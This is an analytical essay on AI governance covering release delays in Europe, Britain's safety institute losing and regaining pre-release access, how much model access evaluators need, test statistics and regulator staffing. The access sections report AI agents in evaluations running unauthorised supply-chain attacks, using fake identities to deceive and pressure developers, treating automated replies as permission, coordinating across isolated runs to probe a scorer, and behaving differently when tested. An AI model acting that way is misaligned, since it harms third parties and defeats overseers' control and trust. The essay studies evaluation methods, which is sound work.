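Researchers can test the claim that regulation keeps products from the public by comparing when companies release the same models in different places. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, did this in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI used the American release as the baseline and searched public sources for the most likely reason a model arrived late in Europe or not at all.

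They found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The total of 68 cases is roughly the sum of the EU and UK cases, so a model held back from both markets probably counts twice. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the cases to regulation. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages.

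Most of the regulatory cases involve data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data, so they support the opponents of compulsory powers less than they first appear to. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the study period. The Commission could not enforce them until after the period ended, so the study cannot measure the effect of its inspection powers.

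Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the researchers think the EU had more delayed releases because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. An inspection law with clear rules might therefore delay fewer releases than a vague one with equally strong powers.

The headline figures also weight every release equally. Britain never had to wait for a model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could use the model through its API on the same day as Americans. Meta accounts for a disproportionate share of the problem. It delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

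Because the study measures European delays against American release dates, it would record no delay if a European rule led a company to postpone a launch everywhere. It would also miss a model that a company abandoned before releasing it anywhere. On the other hand, some companies might have held models back from Europe for commercial reasons and blamed regulators. The study relied on public sources to assign causes and has not gone through formal peer review.

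Delays became less common. The researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that American national security policy may now hinder Europeans more than European regulation does, a view British testers had reason to share within months.

### Washington's request and AISI's interrupted access

AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on 1 September. According to Kelly, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The *Financial Times* cited British officials who saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Later that month Politico gave a different explanation, that the White House had asked for British testers to wait for an American review. According to Kelly, Politico's sources traced the request to the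 White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The reports concerned the models OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that the change followed lobbying by Narayan. The next day the Cabinet Office attributed AISI's renewed testing to work with developers and the US government.

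De Zoete confirmed in a letter that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, but the evidence for the White House request and its reversal comes mainly from newspapers' unnamed sources. The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely.

Critics of voluntary testing can read the episode as proof that developers' promises are unreliable. AISI had long-standing arrangements with both companies, which reportedly set them aside in response to a request they were free to refuse. When AISI regained access in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had been on sale for almost three weeks, so any test of it would have come too late to influence the launch. Britain also had to ask Washington for a favour to regain access that the developers had already promised.

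Defenders can reply that the system recovered quickly. Britain regained access about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, without a lawsuit, a fine or a public quarrel with its closest ally. A senior American official told Politico that reviewing American companies' models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, AISI had to wait its turn but was not banned. That would be consistent with AISI having tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but not with Mythos 5.1 launching before AISI's turn came.

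The June order had made such a queue likely. It lets the American government have a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and does not mention foreign institutes. If officials treat AISI as one of those partners, a developer that gives the government a newly finished model on 1 March might have to keep AISI waiting until 31 March. If the developer then releases the model publicly on 7 April, British testers get only a week with it before release. The industry had worried in May that a 90-day window would cut off allied testers, and a 30-day window can do the same when developers release models soon after finishing them.

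Neither reading gives much reason to think the developers themselves wanted to shut AISI out. The main threat to its access came from another government, and Narayan seemed to accept that this threat could return. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A published agreement between Britain and the United States on how long American agencies may have exclusive access to a model would address that threat more directly than a British power to fine the developer.

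## How much access an evaluator needs

A law or an agreement can promise access to a model without specifying what the evaluator will see. The evaluator might get only the chat window that any customer can use, or might also get the model's weights, its training data and the developer's internal messages. Each additional kind of access lets an evaluator answer new questions, but it also increases the amount of material that someone could leak or steal.

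Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued for deep access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets the evaluator train the model further. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of leading commercial models had worked with only black-box access and a few documents.

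Their main argument is that an evaluator testing a language model from outside needs only one harmful answer to prove that the model can give them, but without further assumptions, no finite number of harmless answers can prove that it can't. People can type so many different things into a model that any set of tests covers only a tiny fraction of them.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least black-box access. This access gives an auditor evidence about how the actual system behaves, works with any model design, and carries less risk than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs more, which depends on what the auditor wants to know.

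### From the public interface to visible reasoning

Testing the public version of a model can show whether an ordinary customer could get something dangerous from it, but trained refusals can hide what the model can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on customers' requests may prevent evaluators from running enough tests for a statistically meaningful result. Evaluators also can't test the public version until the launch, which is too late to influence the launch itself.

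This level of access exposes nothing that customers can't already get. Still, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite research in which people used ordinary access to extract training data, or to train another model on the first one's answers.

A version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past them or stole the weights. Safeguards often include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or the answers to them. AISI switched off the classifiers when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. It ran the model in a simulated security test and checked whether the model stayed within the limits of the task.

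According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

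OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so a test of the public version would mostly have measured the safeguards. For the same reason, the 29.2% figure does not forecast what customers will experience. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. The differences between the three models are probably more reliable than any single figure, unless one model was better at detecting the simulation.

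A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to carry out a real cyberattack. The model can also cause trouble when nobody is misusing it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, using seven models, with classifiers off and internet access on. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. OpenAI notes that the instructions named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

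Visible reasoning helps an evaluator understand why a model did something. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. These steps can show whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it declined to try. Help Net Security reports that in the tests of Astra, the model often asked for permission before an attack, and an automated reply left the decision to the model. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who saw only the actions might have concluded that the model believed it had permission.

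Written reasoning is an incomplete record, however. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how the models reached them. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI itself calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Competitors could also use the reasoning to train their own models.

### Fine-tuning, weights and activations

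Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, lets an evaluator find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training almost entirely. Testing this way matters most for open-weight models and models that customers can fine-tune, because anyone could do the same after release. The evaluator's training examples then become dangerous too, since a thief could use them to undo the model's safety training.

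Charnock and colleagues put this kind of fine-tuning in the grey-box category, together with access to the model's probabilities. An evaluator who sees only answers must ask the same question many times to estimate how often the model gives a particular answer. With the probabilities, the evaluator can estimate this from far fewer attempts. But outsiders have used such probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design.

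An evaluator with access to a model's weights and activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt) can search for failures more systematically. The evaluator can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. Altering the activations directly can also reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, even if nobody would have thought to type the trigger.

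White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. From outside, the auditor can only compare the answers given to conservatives and liberals. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the classifier, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are still imperfect.

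This level carries the greatest risk of theft, because someone with enough internal information might reconstruct parts of the model. It has also been used the least in practice. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model by January 2026. The evidence that these methods find more problems comes from models whose weights were already public. Casper co-wrote both papers, so their endorsements of deep access are not independent of each other.

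### Training data, logs, documents and staff

An evaluator who can examine the training data can see what a model had the chance to learn. They can also check whether the data included the test questions, in which case a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Researchers examining widely used public datasets have found child abuse material that others had overlooked. Companies protect their data because competitors could copy their methods of selecting it, and attackers could study the examples used in safety training. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had given outside evaluators more than a general description of its training data.

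Internal logs can show what a model did when nobody outside the company was testing it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on such records. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR could not have established any of this by sending new prompts to a model.

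METR's own access had large gaps. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could read what the agents had done, but they could not query the main model involved to see what it would do under other conditions. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. Logs do contain things a company has good reason to protect, such as its code, unpublished research and security weaknesses.

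An evaluator with documents and help from staff can check the company's own testing. From a full internal report, the evaluator can tell whether a model got a low score because it lacked an ability or because the test was weak, and whether the company published only the results it got with safeguards switched on. Some developers offer much less. For one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

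Access to developers' code and settings can also save evaluators time. Casper and colleagues point out that finding the right settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months, and an outside team without them would have to repeat that work. An evaluator who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another, but Casper and colleagues think employees may pose a greater risk, because developers regularly recruit from their competitors.

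### When data and compute can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with less access can compensate with other resources. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model each probe could see, how many queries or answers it had, and its size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

The probes had three tasks. The first was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. The second was to detect when a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The third was to detect lies by language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters.

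For the last two tasks, the table gives the chance that a probe rated a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data or a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
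| Manipulated responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised the score by about 0.19 in total, from 0.50 | More data helped up to about 100 queries per model; a larger probe rarely did |
| Lies | 4 open-weight language models | The first internal layer added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

The fairness result makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting more of them. But a probe for detecting manipulation, given only the reported predictions, did no better than guessing however much data it had, because the researchers had chosen false responses that looked plausible.

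In lie detection, internal access and data could partly replace each other. Probes scored 0.92 with one internal layer and 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98. A developer protecting its secrets could therefore have offered one layer and withheld the rest without weakening the audit much.

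But the probes did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More access sometimes made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar form of deception can't rely on a detector just because it did well on familiar ones.

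The experiments don't directly settle what frontier evaluators need. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and none tested for dangerous capabilities. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, which had at most 200,000 parameters, whereas most of the computing in a test of an AI agent goes to running the agent. Goyal and colleagues varied access only up to internal layers, leaving weights, training data and documents for later work. But their results show that the right amount of access differs between questions, so a single legal standard for every audit would give some auditors too little and others more than they need.

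### Matching access to the model

Charnock and colleagues take a more practical approach, sorting access into three Access Levels (ALs) based on what developers have already given evaluators and on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term in detail. The ALs are separate from the assurance levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues use for whole audits.

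| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, versions without safeguards, visible reasoning | Also fine-tuning, probabilities and the responses of classifiers | Also activations, gradients and direct access to classifiers |
| Information | General description of training data; how the safeguards work | Also detailed testing methods and deployment settings | Also detailed contents of the data, and full internal test reports |
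| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with significantly greater capabilities | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

They think developers could offer AL2 now, because existing safeguards can deal with most of its risks. That seems plausible for the kinds of access it includes, since developers have provided each of them to someone before. Evaluators may find it harder to get enough time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, far less than the 20 working days in the Code.

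Deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities needs fewer samples, and one who knows what the company has already tested can look elsewhere. But extra documents help little if the evaluator has no time to read them. Documents also can't always replace access to the model, because a backdoor may be very hard to find from outside, even for someone who has the complete training data.

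Real arrangements also mix the levels. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had internal records of the kind that belong to AL3, but it could not query the main model, which put it below AL1. Publishing exactly what access an evaluator had is more useful than claiming a level.

### How many clean runs are enough

Even an evaluator with the right version of a model can't rule out rare failures without many tests. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set this chance at 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. For large *n*, the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

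If all 122 of AISI's runs in July had been clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been 3/122, or about 2.5%, which is compatible with a model that attacks a real organisation once in every 50 attempts. That limit assumes that all the runs used the same model. Only 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, and 35 clean runs would exclude only failure rates above about 8.6%.

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At that failure rate, a widely used model that carried out a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times daily, so the standard is not unreasonable.

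Unlike 30,000 short questions, 30,000 long tasks are expensive to run. In a later AISI test, models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If these medians were typical of all runs, the total cost would be roughly as follows.

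| Clean runs | Failure rates excluded | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | Above 2.5% | $20,000 and 1,900 hours | $52,000 and 5,200 hours |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | $5 million and 462,000 hours | $13 million and 1.3 million hours |

An evaluator can run many copies of a model at once. To finish 30,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra in 20 working days, or four weeks, it would need almost 700 copies running continuously. A developer that sets a low limit on how many copies can run at once could make a rigorous test impossible without refusing access to anything. Access agreements should specify computing capacity and speed as well as the model version.

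Far fewer runs are enough to show that a model can do something. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 78% under the same conditions. Testing before release is therefore much better at confirming a dangerous ability than at showing that a dangerous behaviour is very rare.

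Evaluators also have to decide how long each run should be. AISI has found that models can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power, so many short runs could underestimate what a model can do. AISI has also released a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. This saves money, but the 3/*n* limit still applies when there are no failures to count.

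The limit also rests on assumptions that may not hold in real tests. In AISI's July incident, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. And a clean record covers only the tasks and conditions tested. A million runs of one hacking challenge would provide little evidence of how the model behaves when it manages a company's email.

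These limits strengthen the case for deeper access. Evaluators don't have to wait for a failure to turn up by chance if they can calculate which inputs are most likely to cause one, or if they can read logs of millions of internal tasks. The logs help only if somebody has a reliable way to search them.

### Secure ways to grant deep access

The controlled cloud interface that Anderljung and colleagues propose could also allow white-box tests. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which evaluators can run almost any such test while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In another version, evaluators write their tests on a mock model and dataset, then submit them to run on the real ones.

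Such interfaces are hard to design. Giving an evaluator a small part of the weights might be fairly safe, while other data that looks harmless could allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and have someone settle the dispute. If that person works for the developer, the company has a veto, so an independent body would be a better choice.

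Cryptographic tools such as secure enclaves may eventually help. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where an evaluator can run a test without seeing the model or showing the developer the test. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient and less troublesome before companies can rely on them at scale.

For the most sensitive work, evaluators can use a secure room on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Developers can also give evaluators temporary accounts that expire automatically, limit each account to the information needed for the job, and record which files evaluators open. These records deter leaks but can reveal what an evaluator suspects, which is why the European Commission may have the logging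 of its own access switched off. Confidentiality agreements are another safeguard, as long as they protect trade secrets without preventing evaluators from reporting danger.

Evaluators also need to protect the public from the models they test. AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the harmful activity had begun three days earlier. AISI's general security monitoring caught the problem, because the test had no monitoring of its own. AISI has since tightened its rules on internet access and is introducing live monitoring of tests. The models in the Zero Energy test had no internet connection, though a configuration error gave them more access to the simulated network than AISI intended. Cutting a model off from the internet makes a test safer but less realistic, so evaluators may need to build better simulations to get the same information.

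### Evidence that a level of access is enough

If an evaluator finds a serious danger with limited access, that access was enough. AISI did not need Astra's weights to discover that the model would carry out unauthorised attacks. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the access may have been too limited to reveal a danger.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by planting a flaw in a model and asking teams with different levels of access to find it. Goyal and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only API access did not. This is evidence that API access is too little for some questions, although one experiment can't show how often. If teams with AL2 found many different planted flaws about as often as teams with AL3, that would be a good reason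 to accept AL2 for flaws of that kind. The planted flaws would have to resemble those that arise naturally, and some would have to be of kinds the teams had never practised on, because the lie detectors failed on unfamiliar cases.

Experience after release can provide a second check. Suppose evaluators with AL1 access clear 20 models, and users or inspectors with deeper access later find serious dangers in five of them that were present all along. The evaluators would have missed problems in at least a quarter of the models. If no dangers were found later, that would be weaker evidence that AL1 is enough, since nobody may have looked hard enough. This check also depends on companies reporting what they discover, which is another reason for governments to require incident reports.

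Nobody has yet published this kind of evidence for closed frontier models. Charnock and colleagues do not settle when evaluators need deeper access, and Goyal and colleagues' method requires a researcher to have every level of access being compared. Only developers, or governments that can obtain equivalent access, could run the comparison on the models that matter most. The European Commission can already demand the weights for an evaluation, and could use a few early inspections to find out how often it needs them.

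## Whether a public body can have enough expertise

The right to demand a model's weights is of little use to an agency whose staff don't know how to test the model. Brundage and colleagues expect most governments to struggle to hire and keep people with that expertise, which is one of their main reasons for preferring private auditors. But testing a frontier model takes several kinds of expertise, and governments are short of only some of them.

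### What governments have and what they must buy

Suppose an agency wants to find out whether a new model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Machine-learning engineers have to get past the model's refusals, build the test and make sure a low score reflects the model's limits rather than a flaw in the test. Virologists have to judge whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. The agency needs enough computing power to run the test many times. If the developer withholds records, it also needs lawyers who can compel disclosure and investigators who can tell what is missing.

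Governments already have much of the specialist knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, especially where it is secret. People who know how to design nuclear weapons mostly work for states or their contractors, and intelligence agencies are among the most skilled at attacking computer networks. In biology, many of the experts work in universities and companies. Britain is now paying to bring more of them together. According to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), the government has allocated £165 million to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative.

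Governments also employ experienced lawyers and investigators. The European Commission has examined cartels and mergers for decades, and there too the companies hold most of the evidence. Far fewer investigators can work out from logs what hundreds of AI agents did. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the October Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

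Machine-learning engineers are the staff governments most often have to recruit from outside. The AI Security Institute, for example, says that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A former interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from within government, where he had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

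Public bodies can buy computing power more easily than they can hire staff. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that renting it from a commercial cloud company could be risky when evaluators are stress-testing powerful models or using sensitive data. AISI has priority access to national supercomputers. The AI Act does not make clear where the EU's AI Office will get the computing power it needs.

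### How the main bodies compare

The table compares the British and American institutes, the EU's AI Office and scientific panel, and Canada's smaller institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. AISI's staffing, budget and computing figures are its own and predate its move to the Cabinet Office. The AI Office's headcount and the salaries come from Gardhouse and colleagues. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Canadian institute lacks enforcement powers.

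| Body | People | Budget | Base pay, senior technical roles | Computing power | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff; total unknown | £66 million a year, before the extra £120 million | $126,000 to $175,000 | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion | None |
| US CAISI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| EU AI Office | 125 in late 2025; size of safety unit unknown | Unknown | $52,000 to $109,000 | Source unclear | Can demand information and access, and supports fines |
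| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 part-time experts | Unknown | Paid by the task | Unknown | Can issue formal warnings, but cannot compel anyone |
| Canada's institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The best-paid specialists at the AI Office earn less than AISI's lowest salary for a senior technical role, and METR pays its research engineers at least $200,000. Leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000 for senior technical roles in their European offices, and sometimes more than $724,000, excluding shares. Gardhouse and colleagues took the company figures from websites that collect salary reports, so the exact ranges are uncertain, but errors in them are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

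Yet AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff on salaries below those at METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, which employs about 30 people in all. AISI can offer recruits access to unreleased models, a great deal of computing power and direct influence on ministers. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a job advertisement, calls the institute the "world's largest and best-funded team" working on the risks of advanced AI.

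The AI Office has had more trouble hiring. In late 2025 it was 15 people short of its goal of 140, and its staff included lawyers, economists and policy analysts as well as technologists. Some worked in units that promote AI instead of regulating it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice proposed 100 people for the safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues blame low pay, slow recruitment, rigid employment rules and pressure to balance appointments between member states.

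On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the Budget confirmed the sum four days later. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the money is for testing and research. It is unclear how many years the money has to cover. It would nearly double AISI's earlier budget of £66 million a year if spread over two years, and increase it by about 45% if spread over four.

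The gaps in the table, which include CAISI's headcount and budget, make it hard to judge how efficiently these bodies work. Their output is also hard to compare. Britain's science department, DSIT, which used to run AISI, says AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but one model can undergo several evaluations, and a brief test may count the same as a thorough one.

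### Institutes come before obligations

Most countries have neither AISI's resources nor the EU's legal powers. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that they call AI middle powers, meaning places that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier developer of their own. Their list includes Brazil, Japan, Kenya, the EU and Britain. (They evidently count Google DeepMind as American.)

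In June and July 2026, five researchers searched these jurisdictions for laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They used a language model to propose many of the classifications and checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded that, to distinguish countries with no rule from those nobody had examined.

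Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those impose a duty on the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Another 30 provisions assign evaluation to a national authority, and 23 set up institutes, testing programmes or toolkits without requiring anyone to use them. They describe this order as "capacity first, obligation deferred". Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

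Schwab and colleagues use "capacity" to mean institutions and mandates. They did not measure staff, budgets or technical skill, so a new institute with three employees would count the same as AISI. They also chose their sample deliberately rather than at random, and built their categories partly from EU law, which helps the EU look thorough. Their draft gives good evidence that governments find it easier to create an institute than to impose a duty on developers, but it does not show that the institutes do their work well.

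Building an institute first can still be sensible, because writing a useful duty also takes expertise. In most provisions, the drafters named a kind of test but did not specify what a model must do to pass it. Only two provisions in the sample mention human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. But duties may be slow to follow. Chile's bill, for example, has been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

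### Ways to close the gap

The most direct remedy is a special pay scale. Raising 100 specialists from the top of the AI Office's range to the top of AISI's would cost $6.6 million a year, not counting pensions and other employment costs. That is much less than the fines the Commission can impose on a large developer. The Commission's standard pay grades are a harder problem than the cost, because other departments that rely on scarce specialists would also want an exception. Even at AISI's salaries, the EU would still pay far less than the companies do.

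An agency can also borrow engineers from universities or companies on secondment for a year or two. This gives it recent experience that its permanent staff may lack. But the engineers leave just as they have learned how the agency works, and the agency has to train their successors. An engineer lent by an AI developer also has a conflict of interest.

Panels of outside experts let an agency consult people who would not take a full-time government job. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the EU's scientific panel up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They advise the AI Office, can help national authorities, and can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that may lead the Commission to evaluate a model. The Commission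 can also appoint individual members to carry out an evaluation.

The panel's weakness is that its members are part-time and have to agree before they can do much. With 60 members, at least 31 would have to support an alert. The member leading a task would need the support of 20 members to request information from a provider, and the AI Office could still refuse to pass the request on. The AI Office pays members for tasks it has requested, but the rules provide no fee for an alert they prepare on their own initiative. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. That leaves at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere, including the United States and Britain, where many frontier researchers work.

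Countries can share testing instead of each building a full institute. A small institute could check how a model behaves in its own language, for example, and rely on AISI for expensive cyber tests. Countries could organise this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which already includes Kenya. But Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that the better-resourced partner in such arrangements sets the agenda and the methods. A mistake in a shared test would also mislead every government that relied on it. Britain's experience in September 2026 suggests that one government can also delay an ally's access to a model.

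An agency that contracts out its testing gets experienced testers without a long recruitment process. It still needs people who can choose the right contractor, specify the test and recognise a bad report. It may also have to wait, because several governments could want the same 30 people at METR in the week before a launch. Unless the contract includes training, most of the practical knowledge stays with the contractor.

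### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

A regulator can delegate so much that it no longer understands what it is approving. This happened to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The way the FAA divided the work with Boeing mattered, as did the rushed schedule that Anderljung and colleagues emphasise.

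The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' own employees to check designs on its behalf. An FAA office of just over 40 people supervised about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The FAA eventually delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing, including approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS, new flight-control software.

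MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

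The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that some FAA flight-test staff had known about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they had not. Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result but did not tell the agency.

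An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and taken too little part in examining it, to judge Boeing's work independently. The House investigators also blamed commercial pressure and conflicts of interest. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical, concluding in 2020 that delegation was basically sound and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it.

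Lack of knowledge explains only part of what the FAA did. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency had technical advice that could have justified grounding the MAX, but its leaders did not act on it. They let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed about three months after the estimate.

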